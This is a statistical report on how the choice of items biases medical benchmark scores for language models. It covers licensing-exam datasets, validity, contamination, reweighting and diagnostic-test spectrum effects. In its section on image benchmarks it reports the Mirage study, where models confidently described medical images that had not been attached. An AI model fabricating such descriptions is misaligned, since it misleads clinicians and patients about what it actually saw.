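# Selection bias in medical benchmarks for language models

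## Medical benchmarks and what selection bias means here

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. These are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that take in text and produce text. An item is one question, case or conversation. Most of the well-known medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions from exams for doctors and medical students, and the leading models score close to the maximum on licensing exams. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 7,485 items from 24 German state exams from 2019 to 2024. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% of the items correctly in the exam that students sit after their second year, and 98.37% in the one after their fifth. On the items without images,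 the students averaged 71% and 75%.

Readers often take a number like that as a measure of ability in medicine. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) pooled 120 evaluations from 41 studies and found that 13 of 16 models scored above a pass mark of 60%. They concluded that the results support a role for the models in medical education and in "decision support", meaning help for clinicians making decisions about patients. Applying exam results to the clinic needs a separate argument, because a licensing exam covers a selection from medicine, chosen by people who had to examine thousands of students in writing. A model's score on that selection can be higher or lower than its accuracy in the work a hospital or patient wants it to do. Selection bias is the part of that difference that comes from the choice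 of items.

### How a model takes a test

The model has no patient to examine and receives only text, usually an instruction, the question and the lettered options. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, for example, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used a prompt that named the subject, gave up to five solved examples, presented the new question and ended with the word "Answer". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. Current models tend to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, so the evaluator's software has to extract the chosen letter from a longer reply.

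The score is the fraction of items for which the model picks the correct letter. Blind guessing among four options earns about 25%. Dangerous and harmless errors lower the score equally, and a lucky guess counts as much as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

### Four common benchmarks

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that MedQA was the most frequently used benchmark in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from real and mock medical board exams that were publicly available online. Two parts of MedQA are in Chinese, but English-language results normally refer to the part modelled on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has 12,723 questions, including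 1,273 in the test set. Nearly all of them describe a patient. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and mentions unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and a culture grows nothing. The correct answer is chlamydia, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The team deleted one wrong option from each question, which makes guessing slightly easier than in the original exam. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7%.

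MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about a dozen words. They come from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock versions of those exams. A typical question asks which of four ultrasound findings in pregnancy is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. The answers to the 6,150 test questions are not public, so some evaluators use the validation questions instead.

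*PubMedQA* takes its questions from research papers rather than an exam. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) searched a database of biomedical articles for papers with a question as their title and removed the conclusion from each abstract. The task is to answer the title with yes, no or maybe. One item asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, afterwards. The abstract gives a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is yes. Annotators labelled 1,000 items by hand, and 500 of these serve as the test set. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 55%.

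The fourth, MMLU, is a general test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Students collected its 15,908 questions, which cover 57 subjects, by hand from free online sources. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) selected six subjects close to medicine (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology), with 1,089 test questions in total. In one professional-medicine question, a patient's calcium falls after a surgeon ties off several blood vessels while removing the thyroid, and the model has to name the vessel whose damage explains the fall. One college-medicine question is about the main factors that determine success in sport.

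Singhal and colleagues combined all four with three sets of health questions from the public, which require written answers, in a collection called MultiMedQA. Their model Flan-PaLM set records on the multiple-choice sets. On the public's questions, clinicians judged only 61.9% of its answers consistent with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. Software can mark the multiple-choice sets for almost no money, while the written answers needed human raters, which probably partly explains why the four became the usual benchmarks.

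*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on three of the four benchmarks in September 2026. It did not include Claude or Gemini, so the best scores below may not be the highest any model has achieved.

| Benchmark | Origin of the items | Items in the test set | Best score, Nananukul and Kejriwal | Human expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exam, real and mock | 1,273 | 94.7% | 87% |
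| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 6,150 (1,000 validation questions used) | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research papers | 500 | 81.6% | 78% |
| MMLU, six subjects | Free practice questions and course material | 1,089 | not tested | not given |

Only the licensing exam is close to its ceiling. On PubMedQA the best score has barely moved since 2023, when GPT-4 reached 81.2%.

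### Selection bias and validity

The target use is the clinical or consumer setting about which a score is meant to tell us something, for instance advising a general practice on drug changes for patients with several chronic diseases. Selection bias is then a systematic difference between the benchmark score and performance in the target use that arises from how the items were chosen. With the same scoring rule on both sides, and nothing else different between them, one can write it as

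selection bias = expected score on items chosen the benchmark's way − expected score on items as they occur in the target use.

A positive value means that the benchmark overstates the model's performance, and a negative value means that it understates performance. The sign depends on both the model and the test. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than hospital notes do. For the practice that wants help with drug changes, MedQA will overstate the performance of a model that is better at diagnosis than at adjusting doses, and understate that of a model with the opposite strengths.

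The German exams show how much item selection alone can change the same model's score on the same exam. On the text-only items of the later exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.86%. Cirkel and colleagues then selected the 197 items that at most 30% of students had answered correctly, and Gemini still scored 97.97% on those. On the 323 items that at least two of the leading models had missed, it scored 89.16%, and the open-weight model GLM-5 fell from 96.42% to 52.01%. Some of the drop on this last set is built in, because the models' own errors determined which items were included.

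Psychologists have terms for whether a test measures what its users think it measures, and Alaa and colleagues apply them to medical benchmarks. Content validity is how well a test's items represent the field it claims to cover. In the MedMCQA test set, 19.6% of the questions are on dentistry, 6.1% on general medicine and 3.1% on paediatrics, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). A children's hospital could therefore learn little from a model's overall score about how well it answers paediatric questions. Kasagga and colleagues write that licensing exams have "strong content validity". That may well be true of them as tests of what a new doctor should know, but it doesn't make them a representative sample of doctors' daily work or of what patients type into a chatbot.

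Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outside measure, such as accuracy on real patients. Alaa and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the doctor's plan contained the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer, and checked whether a model that got the question right also got the notes right. GPT-4 scored 71% on the questions and 28% on the notes. It scored 29% on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, so its success on an exam question barely predicted its success on the matching notes. Llama 3 showed a larger rise, from 48% to 56%. These are old models, GPT-4 often gave no answer to the notes at all, and two cases with the same diagnosis can differ enormously in difficulty, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate for current systems.

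Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If MedQA measures medical knowledge, a model's score should not depend heavily on seeing the answer in a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options on MedQA, MedMCQA and a smaller set called MedBullets, and had another model mark the free-text replies. The mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Recognizing the answer evidently contributes to the usual score, but how much is harder to say, because some exam questions lack a unique answer without the options. The ultrasound question above, for example, has several defensible answers if the four findings aren't listed.

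### Chance error, contamination and answer position

A score on a limited number of items would change slightly if different items were drawn from the same source. If *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. That is 1.2 percentage points for the best MedQA result (94.7% on 1,273 items) and 3.5 points for the best MedBullets result (89.1% on 303 items). Four times as many items would halve these margins, but would not reduce selection bias if they came from the same exams by the same rules. A MedQA with a million questions would still measure only accuracy on USMLE-style questions, though very precisely.

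Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Cirkel and colleagues cite an earlier check that looked for shared runs of eight words and detected 99.21% of MedQA's test questions in a large open collection of training text. Stock phrases of exam prose can be that long, so the true share of copied questions may be lower. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead showed each model only the answer options and had it reconstruct the missing question. The most successful model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. When models answered with the options shown, they scored 7.4 points higher on average on questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, at least 55.9% of all questions were ones it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. The test is also rough, because a model can infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it.

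Using new, unpublished items removes contamination but does not reduce selection bias. The German exams come close to a natural test of this. The examining institute supplied the items directly and restricts access to them, so they are less exposed than MedQA, and the best models still score above 98%. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of that performance, but the scores still only measure performance on exam questions.

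Machine-learning papers also use "selection bias" for a model's unrelated tendency to prefer an option for its letter or position, such as choosing A more often than the content warrants. Shuffling the options and checking whether the answer changes can detect this tendency, which could occur even on a perfectly representative set of questions. The rest of this report does not use the term in that sense.

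### Where selection enters

Anyone building a benchmark needs items with agreed answers. This favors exams, which come with answer keys, over sources such as patients' messages to clinics, which don't.

Benchmark developers then filter the questions. Pal and colleagues dropped questions that relied on images or tables, and removed others using a list of words that included "equation", "map" and "India". The annotators of PubMedQA discarded questions when they could not agree on an answer, which removed some of the most contestable evidence. Such rules can affect scores considerably. On the earlier German exam, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.26% of the text-only items correctly and 82.50% of those with images, so a text-only version would have hidden its main weakness.

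The items that survive selection have a particular mix of topics, patients and difficulty, whether or not anybody planned it. Benchmark makers who keep the items that current models get wrong lower the scores, as happened with the 323 German items. A benchmark can also have far fewer separate scenarios than items. In the later German exam, several consecutive questions often concern the same patient. When many responses come from only a few cases, the peculiarities of those cases can dominate the result.

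Each case also comes with information already gathered. In MedQA, the case of the man with painful urination includes his sexual history, urine examination and culture results. In a clinic, someone has to think of asking about the trip and ordering the tests, but the item does not require this.

Selection also happens after testing, when someone decides which results to publish. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Qwen 3.7 Plus, one of the two top scorers, scored 7.7 points above the human expert baseline on MedQA and 6.2 points below it on MedMCQA. A press release could accurately quote either result alone and so present the model as better or worse than human experts.

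## How the mix of questions changes a score

A benchmark score is an average over different types of question, weighted by each type's share of the questions. A different mix of the same types would give the same model a different score, even if every question were flawless. The score also depends on how hard the questions of each type are, and they may be easier or harder than real cases of that type. Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of difficulty within each type.

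### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose that every benchmark item and every case in the target use belongs to exactly one question type. For each type *k*, four numbers matter:

- *qₖ*, the type's share of the benchmark
- *pₖ*, its share of the target use
- *bₖ*, the model's accuracy on benchmark items of this type
- *uₖ*, the model's accuracy on cases of this type as they occur in use

With Σ standing for a sum over all types, the benchmark score is Σ*qₖbₖ* and the accuracy in use is Σ*pₖuₖ*. A useful halfway point is Σ*pₖbₖ*, the score the model would get if the benchmark kept its own items but took on the shares of the target use. Subtracting this number and adding it back gives

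Σ*qₖbₖ* − Σ*pₖuₖ* = Σ(*qₖ* − *pₖ*)*bₖ* + Σ*pₖ*(*bₖ* − *uₖ*).

The left side is the selection bias if the scoring rule is the same in both settings. On the right, Σ(*qₖ* − *pₖ*)*bₖ* is the mix effect, which is positive when the benchmark has too many items of the types the model is good at. The other sum, Σ*pₖ*(*bₖ* − *uₖ*), is the difficulty effect, which is positive when benchmark items are, on balance, easier for the model than real cases of the same type.

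The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to explain differences between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). One population may have a higher death rate because it contains more old people, or because its people die at higher rates than people of the same age in the other population. Machine-learning researchers use the same split to explain why a model performs differently in a new setting. For example, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in performance into "covariate shift" (different cases) and "outcome shift" (different results on the same kind of case).

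### An invented example

A general practice wants a language model for three types of question: diagnosing a written case, adjusting treatment for a chronic disease, and judging from a patient's message how urgently they need to be seen. Most of the benchmark's questions are about diagnosis. All figures in the table are invented, and we assume for now that real cases are exactly as hard as benchmark questions of the same type.

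| | Share of benchmark | Share in the practice | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 80% | 25% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Chronic disease | 15% | 40% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Urgency | 5% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| **Benchmark score** | | | 91.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| **Accuracy in use** | | | 76.8% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

Model A's benchmark score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.91. With the practice's mix of questions, the same three accuracies give 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.7675. The benchmark overstates A's accuracy at the practice by 14.25 percentage points and B's by 5.75, and it understates C's by 5.5. If the practice bought the model with the highest benchmark score, it would get the least accurate of the three for its own questions.

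A scores 5 points higher than B on diagnosis, 5 points lower on chronic disease and 15 points lower on urgency. A therefore scores higher overall only when the share of diagnosis questions is larger than the share of chronic disease questions plus three times the share of urgency questions. The benchmark meets this condition (80% against 30%), but the practice falls far short of it (25% against 145%).

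In real data the shifts can be smaller. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled items from 54 benchmarks, labelled them by subject and tested 15 open-weight models on sets of 1,000 items. The sets were random, stratified by subject, or matched to the subject mix of one of two general-purpose tests, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's accuracy in English varied across these four mixes by 3.4 points on average and 4.95 at most. All four mixes are broad, however, and subject shares could easily change much more between a licensing exam and a clinic.

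The models' rankings were less stable than their scores, with 29.5% of pairs of models switching order between science questions and questions on art and sport. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assembled a set of questions for an English-language legal chatbot, a different model came first than on the general set.

### When real cases are easier or harder

Now suppose the practice tests Model A on its own cases and finds accuracies of 85%, 70% and 65%. The practice's diagnoses and treatment decisions are harder than the benchmark's, while its patients' messages are slightly easier. Model A's accuracy in use is then 72.0%, and the gap has grown to 19 points. The mix effect accounts for 14.25 of those points and the difficulty effect for 4.75.

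This division is partly a convention. Kitagawa multiplied the differences in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and the differences in rates by the average of their shares. Her version splits the same 19 points into 12 and 7. This report uses a one-sided version, which *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) also gives. Its mix effect depends only on benchmark results and the target shares, so a clinic can calculate it before anyone has tried the model on a real case.

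The two effects can also cancel. If A got 100%, 95% and 80% of the practice's cases right, its accuracy in use would be 91.0%, the same as its benchmark score, because a difficulty effect of −14.25 points would offset the mix effect. So agreement between a benchmark and one clinic's results doesn't show that the benchmark has the right mix, and the two may differ in a clinic with other patients.

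### A type with no items

Many benchmarks leave out some type of question that matters in use. If the benchmark above had no questions on urgency, it would not measure Model A's accuracy on 35% of the practice's cases. Diagnosis and chronic disease together contribute 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.5575 to the model's accuracy in use, and urgency could contribute anything from 0 to 0.35. The accuracy in use could therefore be anywhere from 55.8% to 90.8%.

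The gap between these bounds equals the missing type's share of the target use, and adding more items on diagnosis would not narrow it. The benchmark score would rise to 92.6%, because the average would no longer include the model's weakest type. A's accuracy in use could not be that high even if A judged every urgent message correctly.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Model B's bounds would be 56.5% and 91.5%, almost the same as A's. B is ahead by 0.75 points on the cases the benchmark covers, but A would score higher overall if it were more than about 2.1 points better at judging urgency.

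Narrower bounds require an assumption or new data. Assuming that A judges between 50% and 80% of urgent messages correctly narrows the range to 73.3–83.8%, but the benchmark provides no evidence for that assumption. Adding fifty well-chosen messages with agreed answers would probably narrow the range more than adding another thousand diagnosis questions.

### Reweighting

If the benchmark has items of every type, reweighting can correct for its mix without new items. The score is recomputed with each type counted by its share in the target use, Σ*pₖbₖ*. In the example, each diagnosis item gets a weight of 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, and each urgency item gets 0.35/0.05, or 7. Model A's score falls from 91.0% to 76.8%.

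Statisticians call this direct standardization, and it is older than Kitagawa's method. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces it to a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843, Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by the average age at which their residents died. The following month, the actuary Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages. He calculated what each district's average age at death would have been if its population had the same distribution of ages as the capital's.

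Reweighting makes a score less precise. If the benchmark has 1,000 independent items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points either way on A's original score and 5.4 points on the reweighted score. About three-quarters of the reweighted score's variance comes from the 50 urgency items, each of which now counts seven times as much. A new set of 1,000 items, chosen to match the practice's mix of questions, would have a margin of 2.5 points. Small shares are common. For example, a children's hospital that reweighted MedMCQA would have to base its whole estimate on about 190 paediatric questions.

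Reweighting can't make up for a missing question type, because there are no items of that type to weight. It can only adjust the balance among the types that are present. For A without the urgency questions, this gives 85.8%, which is A's expected accuracy on only the practice's diagnosis and chronic disease questions.

Reweighting also doesn't correct for the difficulty effect, because it still uses the benchmark accuracies. In the example where real accuracies were 85%, 70% and 65%, it would bring the estimate down to 76.8%, still 4.75 points too high. In the example where the two effects cancelled, the original score was right, and reweighting would make it wrong by 14.25 points. Someone who reweights assumes that test items and real cases of the same type are equally hard, and only results on real cases can show whether they are.

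Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the same distinction for a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data can help. But if similar people are employed at different rates in the two states, or if Maryland has kinds of people that West Virginia lacks, it is necessary to collect data in Maryland.

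The result also depends on how finely one divides the types. Keiding and Clayton retell a calculation by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who compared the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with those of other men of the same ages. There were 341 deaths among the doctors, compared with 301 expected at national death rates, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392. Doctors tended to live where death rates were high, and fewer of them died than the rates in those places predicted.

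The "chronic disease" type in the example could hide a similar difference, because it includes both a patient who needs a slightly higher dose of one drug and a patient with five diseases and eleven drugs. If the practice has more of the complicated patients than the benchmark, accuracy drops, but this counts as a difficulty effect and reweighting doesn't correct for it. Splitting the type into simple and complicated cases would make the drop a mix effect, which reweighting can remove. But each split leaves fewer items per type, which increases the margin of error.

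### The same problem in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers met this problem decades before language models, in studies of diagnostic tests such as blood tests and scans. These studies usually measure sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice, though textbooks often treat both measures as fixed properties of a test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why the range of patients matters in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

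Most diseases come in degrees, and every test is sometimes wrong. Errors are most likely in people close to the line between having the disease and not having it, so a test's error rate depends on how many such people are in the study. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical pregnancy test. In an antenatal clinic it would look excellent, because most of the women there are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who clearly aren't. In the wider community, the test would miss more pregnancies, because some would be in their first days.

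*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect for urine dipsticks in 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before seeing any result, clinicians estimated each patient's probability of having a urinary infection. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% in patients with an estimate above 50%, who had many of the typical symptoms, and 56% in the rest. The 56% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 79%.

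If both figures are accurate, the dipstick's overall sensitivity depends on the share of infected patients who have typical symptoms. If 80% do, sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.56 = 85%. If only 20% do, it is 63%. A language model's score depends on the mix of questions in the same way. An exam case written so that one diagnosis fits best probably resembles the typical patients more than the others.

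A doctor who sees a positive test result wants to know the predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two studies of a new test for bacterial infection in patients with colds and sore throats. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other took its patients from the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

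Suppose 100 of the doctor's next 1,000 patients have a bacterial infection. If the hospital study's figures hold, the test will correctly identify 97 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 900, so 78% of positive results will be right. If the figures from the general population hold, the test will correctly identify 72 and wrongly flag 72, so 50% of positive results will be right.

Predictive value also changes with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Merck Manuals' *Distribution of test results of a hypothetical leukocyte esterase test* describes a urine test with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 85%. If 5% of 1,000 women have an infection, the test produces 36 true and 144 false positives, so the predictive value is 20%. In the companion table, 30% of the women have an infection, and the same test produces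 213 true and 105 false positives, so the predictive value is 67%.

### Many items from few cases

The margins of error above assume that the items are independent. Benchmark builders often write a case once and then produce variants with a different age, sex or wording, and a model that misunderstands the case is likely to get most of the variants wrong. The standard correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965), is the design effect:

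design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of items per case, and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variance in results that lies between cases. If the model always gets either all variants of a case right or all of them wrong, *ρ* is 1. If its result on one variant doesn't help predict its result on another, *ρ* is 0. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

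If a benchmark has 1,000 items, made up of 20 variants of each of 50 cases, and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 items then give only as much information as about 95 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 91% grows by a factor of √10.5, from 1.8 to 5.7 points. Writing more variants would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of cases divided by *ρ*, which is 100 here. With the same *ρ*, an error rate based on two scenarios could never have an effective sample size above four.

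The effect of related questions on a score's standard error varies widely between benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for related questions, using models from the AI developer Anthropic. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected error was three times as large as the uncorrected one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

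*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the average *ρ* across 30 models is 0.90. The design effect is about 40, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, scored within a point of each other, which is too close for the benchmark to separate them.

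A model's repeated answers to the same question are also correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and these 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

A pair of variants is the best way to find out whether a model recommends an ambulance for a man and rest at home for a woman with identical symptoms. But variants can't substitute for patients with other diseases. For small benchmarks, even the corrected margins of error may be too narrow, because the usual formulas rely on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points.

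### When a narrow test is harmless

If a model is equally accurate on every question type, the mix effect is zero whatever the shares are. Otherwise, the effect is at most the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy by question type, multiplied by the share of the benchmark that would have to be replaced to match the target use. In the example, that share is 55%. Model A's accuracies are up to 35 points apart, so its limit is 19.25 points, and its actual mix effect is 14.25. The limit for model B is 8.25 points.

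This argument requires testing the model on every question type. A very high score on the types in the benchmark is weak evidence about the others. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored much lower on the German exam items with images. Real cases must also be about as hard as the test items, because equal accuracy across types doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

Even when a model is as accurate in practice as on a benchmark, the share of its alarms that are justified can differ. For example, a model that recognizes 90% of emergencies and correctly reassures 90% of other patients is 90% accurate on any mix of the two. On a benchmark where half the cases are emergencies, 90% of its alarms are justified. In a messaging service where 2% of cases are emergencies, it will raise 18 justified alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only about 16% of its alarms are justified.

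A different mix of questions can change models' scores without changing their ranking. If one model is better than another on every type of question, it will score higher under any mix, and the mix will affect only the size of its lead. In the invented example, no model is better than another on every type, so the order could change.

A narrow test is also harmless if the claim is equally narrow. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an estimate from a limited range of patients is valid for that group, and that the error comes from applying it to a wider one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the later German exam is a good estimate of how often the model answers such questions correctly. A publisher who wanted a model to check the answer key of a practice book for that exam could use the score with almost no adjustment.

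## Exam questions as the raw material

The gaps in a medical benchmark depend largely on where its questions come from. Exam boards write questions to decide which students may practise medicine, and benchmark developers adapt them so that software can score answers by comparing letters. Both groups leave out clinical problems that don't suit their purpose, so the benchmark has no items for some question types. They also simplify many of the problems they keep. These tend to be easier than real cases of the same type, which adds to the difficulty effect.

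### From exam question to benchmark item

A licensing exam is only one of the checks on a future doctor. Students who sit it have usually spent years in training, where senior colleagues judge how they take histories, examine patients and write notes. The exam can therefore concentrate on knowledge. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* that no exam could cover every clinical situation, so examiners test what people know and trust them to apply it. Language models retain far more facts than any student but may apply them inconsistently. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a student's.

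Multiple-choice exams leave out much of a doctor's work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts the medical uses of AI into five categories, which clinicians checked. The categories include writing up visits and procedures and preparing education materials for patients, neither of which these exams test.

Exam writers trim a case to the facts that matter, plus perhaps one or two that mislead. A real record may contain two conflicting medication lists, or a diagnosis entered by mistake ten years ago. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, describes exams and written cases as testing "only a restricted subset of clinical reasoning". The untested skills include gathering information in sequence and interpreting incomplete or contradictory evidence. Some newer benchmarks test some of these skills by using conversations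 or hospital records.

Each question also needs one correct answer that examiners can defend if a candidate complains. This rules out most decisions that depend on what the patient wants, such as whether a frail 85-year-old should have an operation that might prolong life but reduce independence. It also rules out cases where competent doctors would disagree or say it is too early to tell. Because the correct answer is always on the list, the questions never test whether a model can recognize that every option is wrong.

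Developers of text-only benchmarks usually drop questions with images, as MedMCQA's did. This removes much of radiology and dermatology, and the reading of heart tracings. Benchmarks with images fill this gap, but they always supply the image, whereas in practice an upload can fail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they had not attached. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing image, its answers leaned towards disease and often named urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

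Finally, software compares the model's letter with the key, so a request for more information counts as a wrong answer. Evaluators also use different rules to find the letter in a long reply. Wen and colleagues marked a reply such as "A, B, or D" as incorrect. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, calculated accuracy twice for each benchmark, once from the first letter in each reply and once from the last, and reported the higher figure. Their rule allows for different styles of answer, but it can raise a score and never lower it.

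### How much testing relied on exams

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review in *JAMA* of 519 studies from 2022 to 2024. About one in 20 used real patient data. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Inside Precision Medicine reports that 95.4% of the studies used accuracy as the main measure. Only 1.2% examined whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

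These figures describe the first two years or so after the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed since. Ren and colleagues list 24 benchmarks. Four of the five from 2022 or earlier consist entirely of multiple-choice questions, compared with four of the nine from 2025. The other five from 2025 include simulated consultations, written answers to patients' questions and predictions from hospital records. Because the list is a selection, it shows the direction of the change but not its size.

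Later reviews find more variety but little agreement on method. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) describes the evidence as heterogeneous and reports that researchers still don't apply standard evaluation methods consistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that models' performance is much less uniform when tests include the demands that exams leave out, and that the results show neither that models match clinicians nor that they simply fail.

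### Replacing the correct answer

If a model works out the answer to an exam question, small changes to the format shouldn't matter much. Several teams have tested this by altering the questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In one question, this option replaced "Reassurance" and became the correct answer because all the other options were wrong. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed the new answer for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

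Every model did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so the drop suggests the models were matching familiar patterns.

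But the two versions don't require quite the same reasoning. A model can answer the original by ranking the correct option above the others, but to choose "none" it has to decide that each of the others is wrong. Many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step, so when the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible. This is probably why so many of the 100 altered questions failed the clinician's check. A second clinician might have rejected some of the remaining 68, and the team did not test doctors on them.

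But odd questions can't explain the whole drop, because all six models answered the same ones. DeepSeek-R1 answered eight more of the original questions correctly than Llama did, and 28 more of the altered ones. At least 28 altered questions were therefore clear enough for DeepSeek-R1 to answer correctly, though Llama got them wrong. Llama may have relied on a familiar answer being present, or it may have avoided an option that is rarely correct in exams. Adding "none" as a wrong option to unaltered questions would help distinguish these explanations.

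The altered question can arise in practice. A doctor may ask whether a rash is eczema, psoriasis or ringworm when it is something else, and a useful assistant would say so. Other tests of this kind are less like clinical work. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that checked whether medical models coped with altered or misleading input. Only 11 used questions or tasks that a clinician might plausibly give a model in routine work. Most of the others relied on deliberate deception, which is relevant to security but is weak evidence of how often a model would fail an honest user.

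### Shuffling, rewording and removing options

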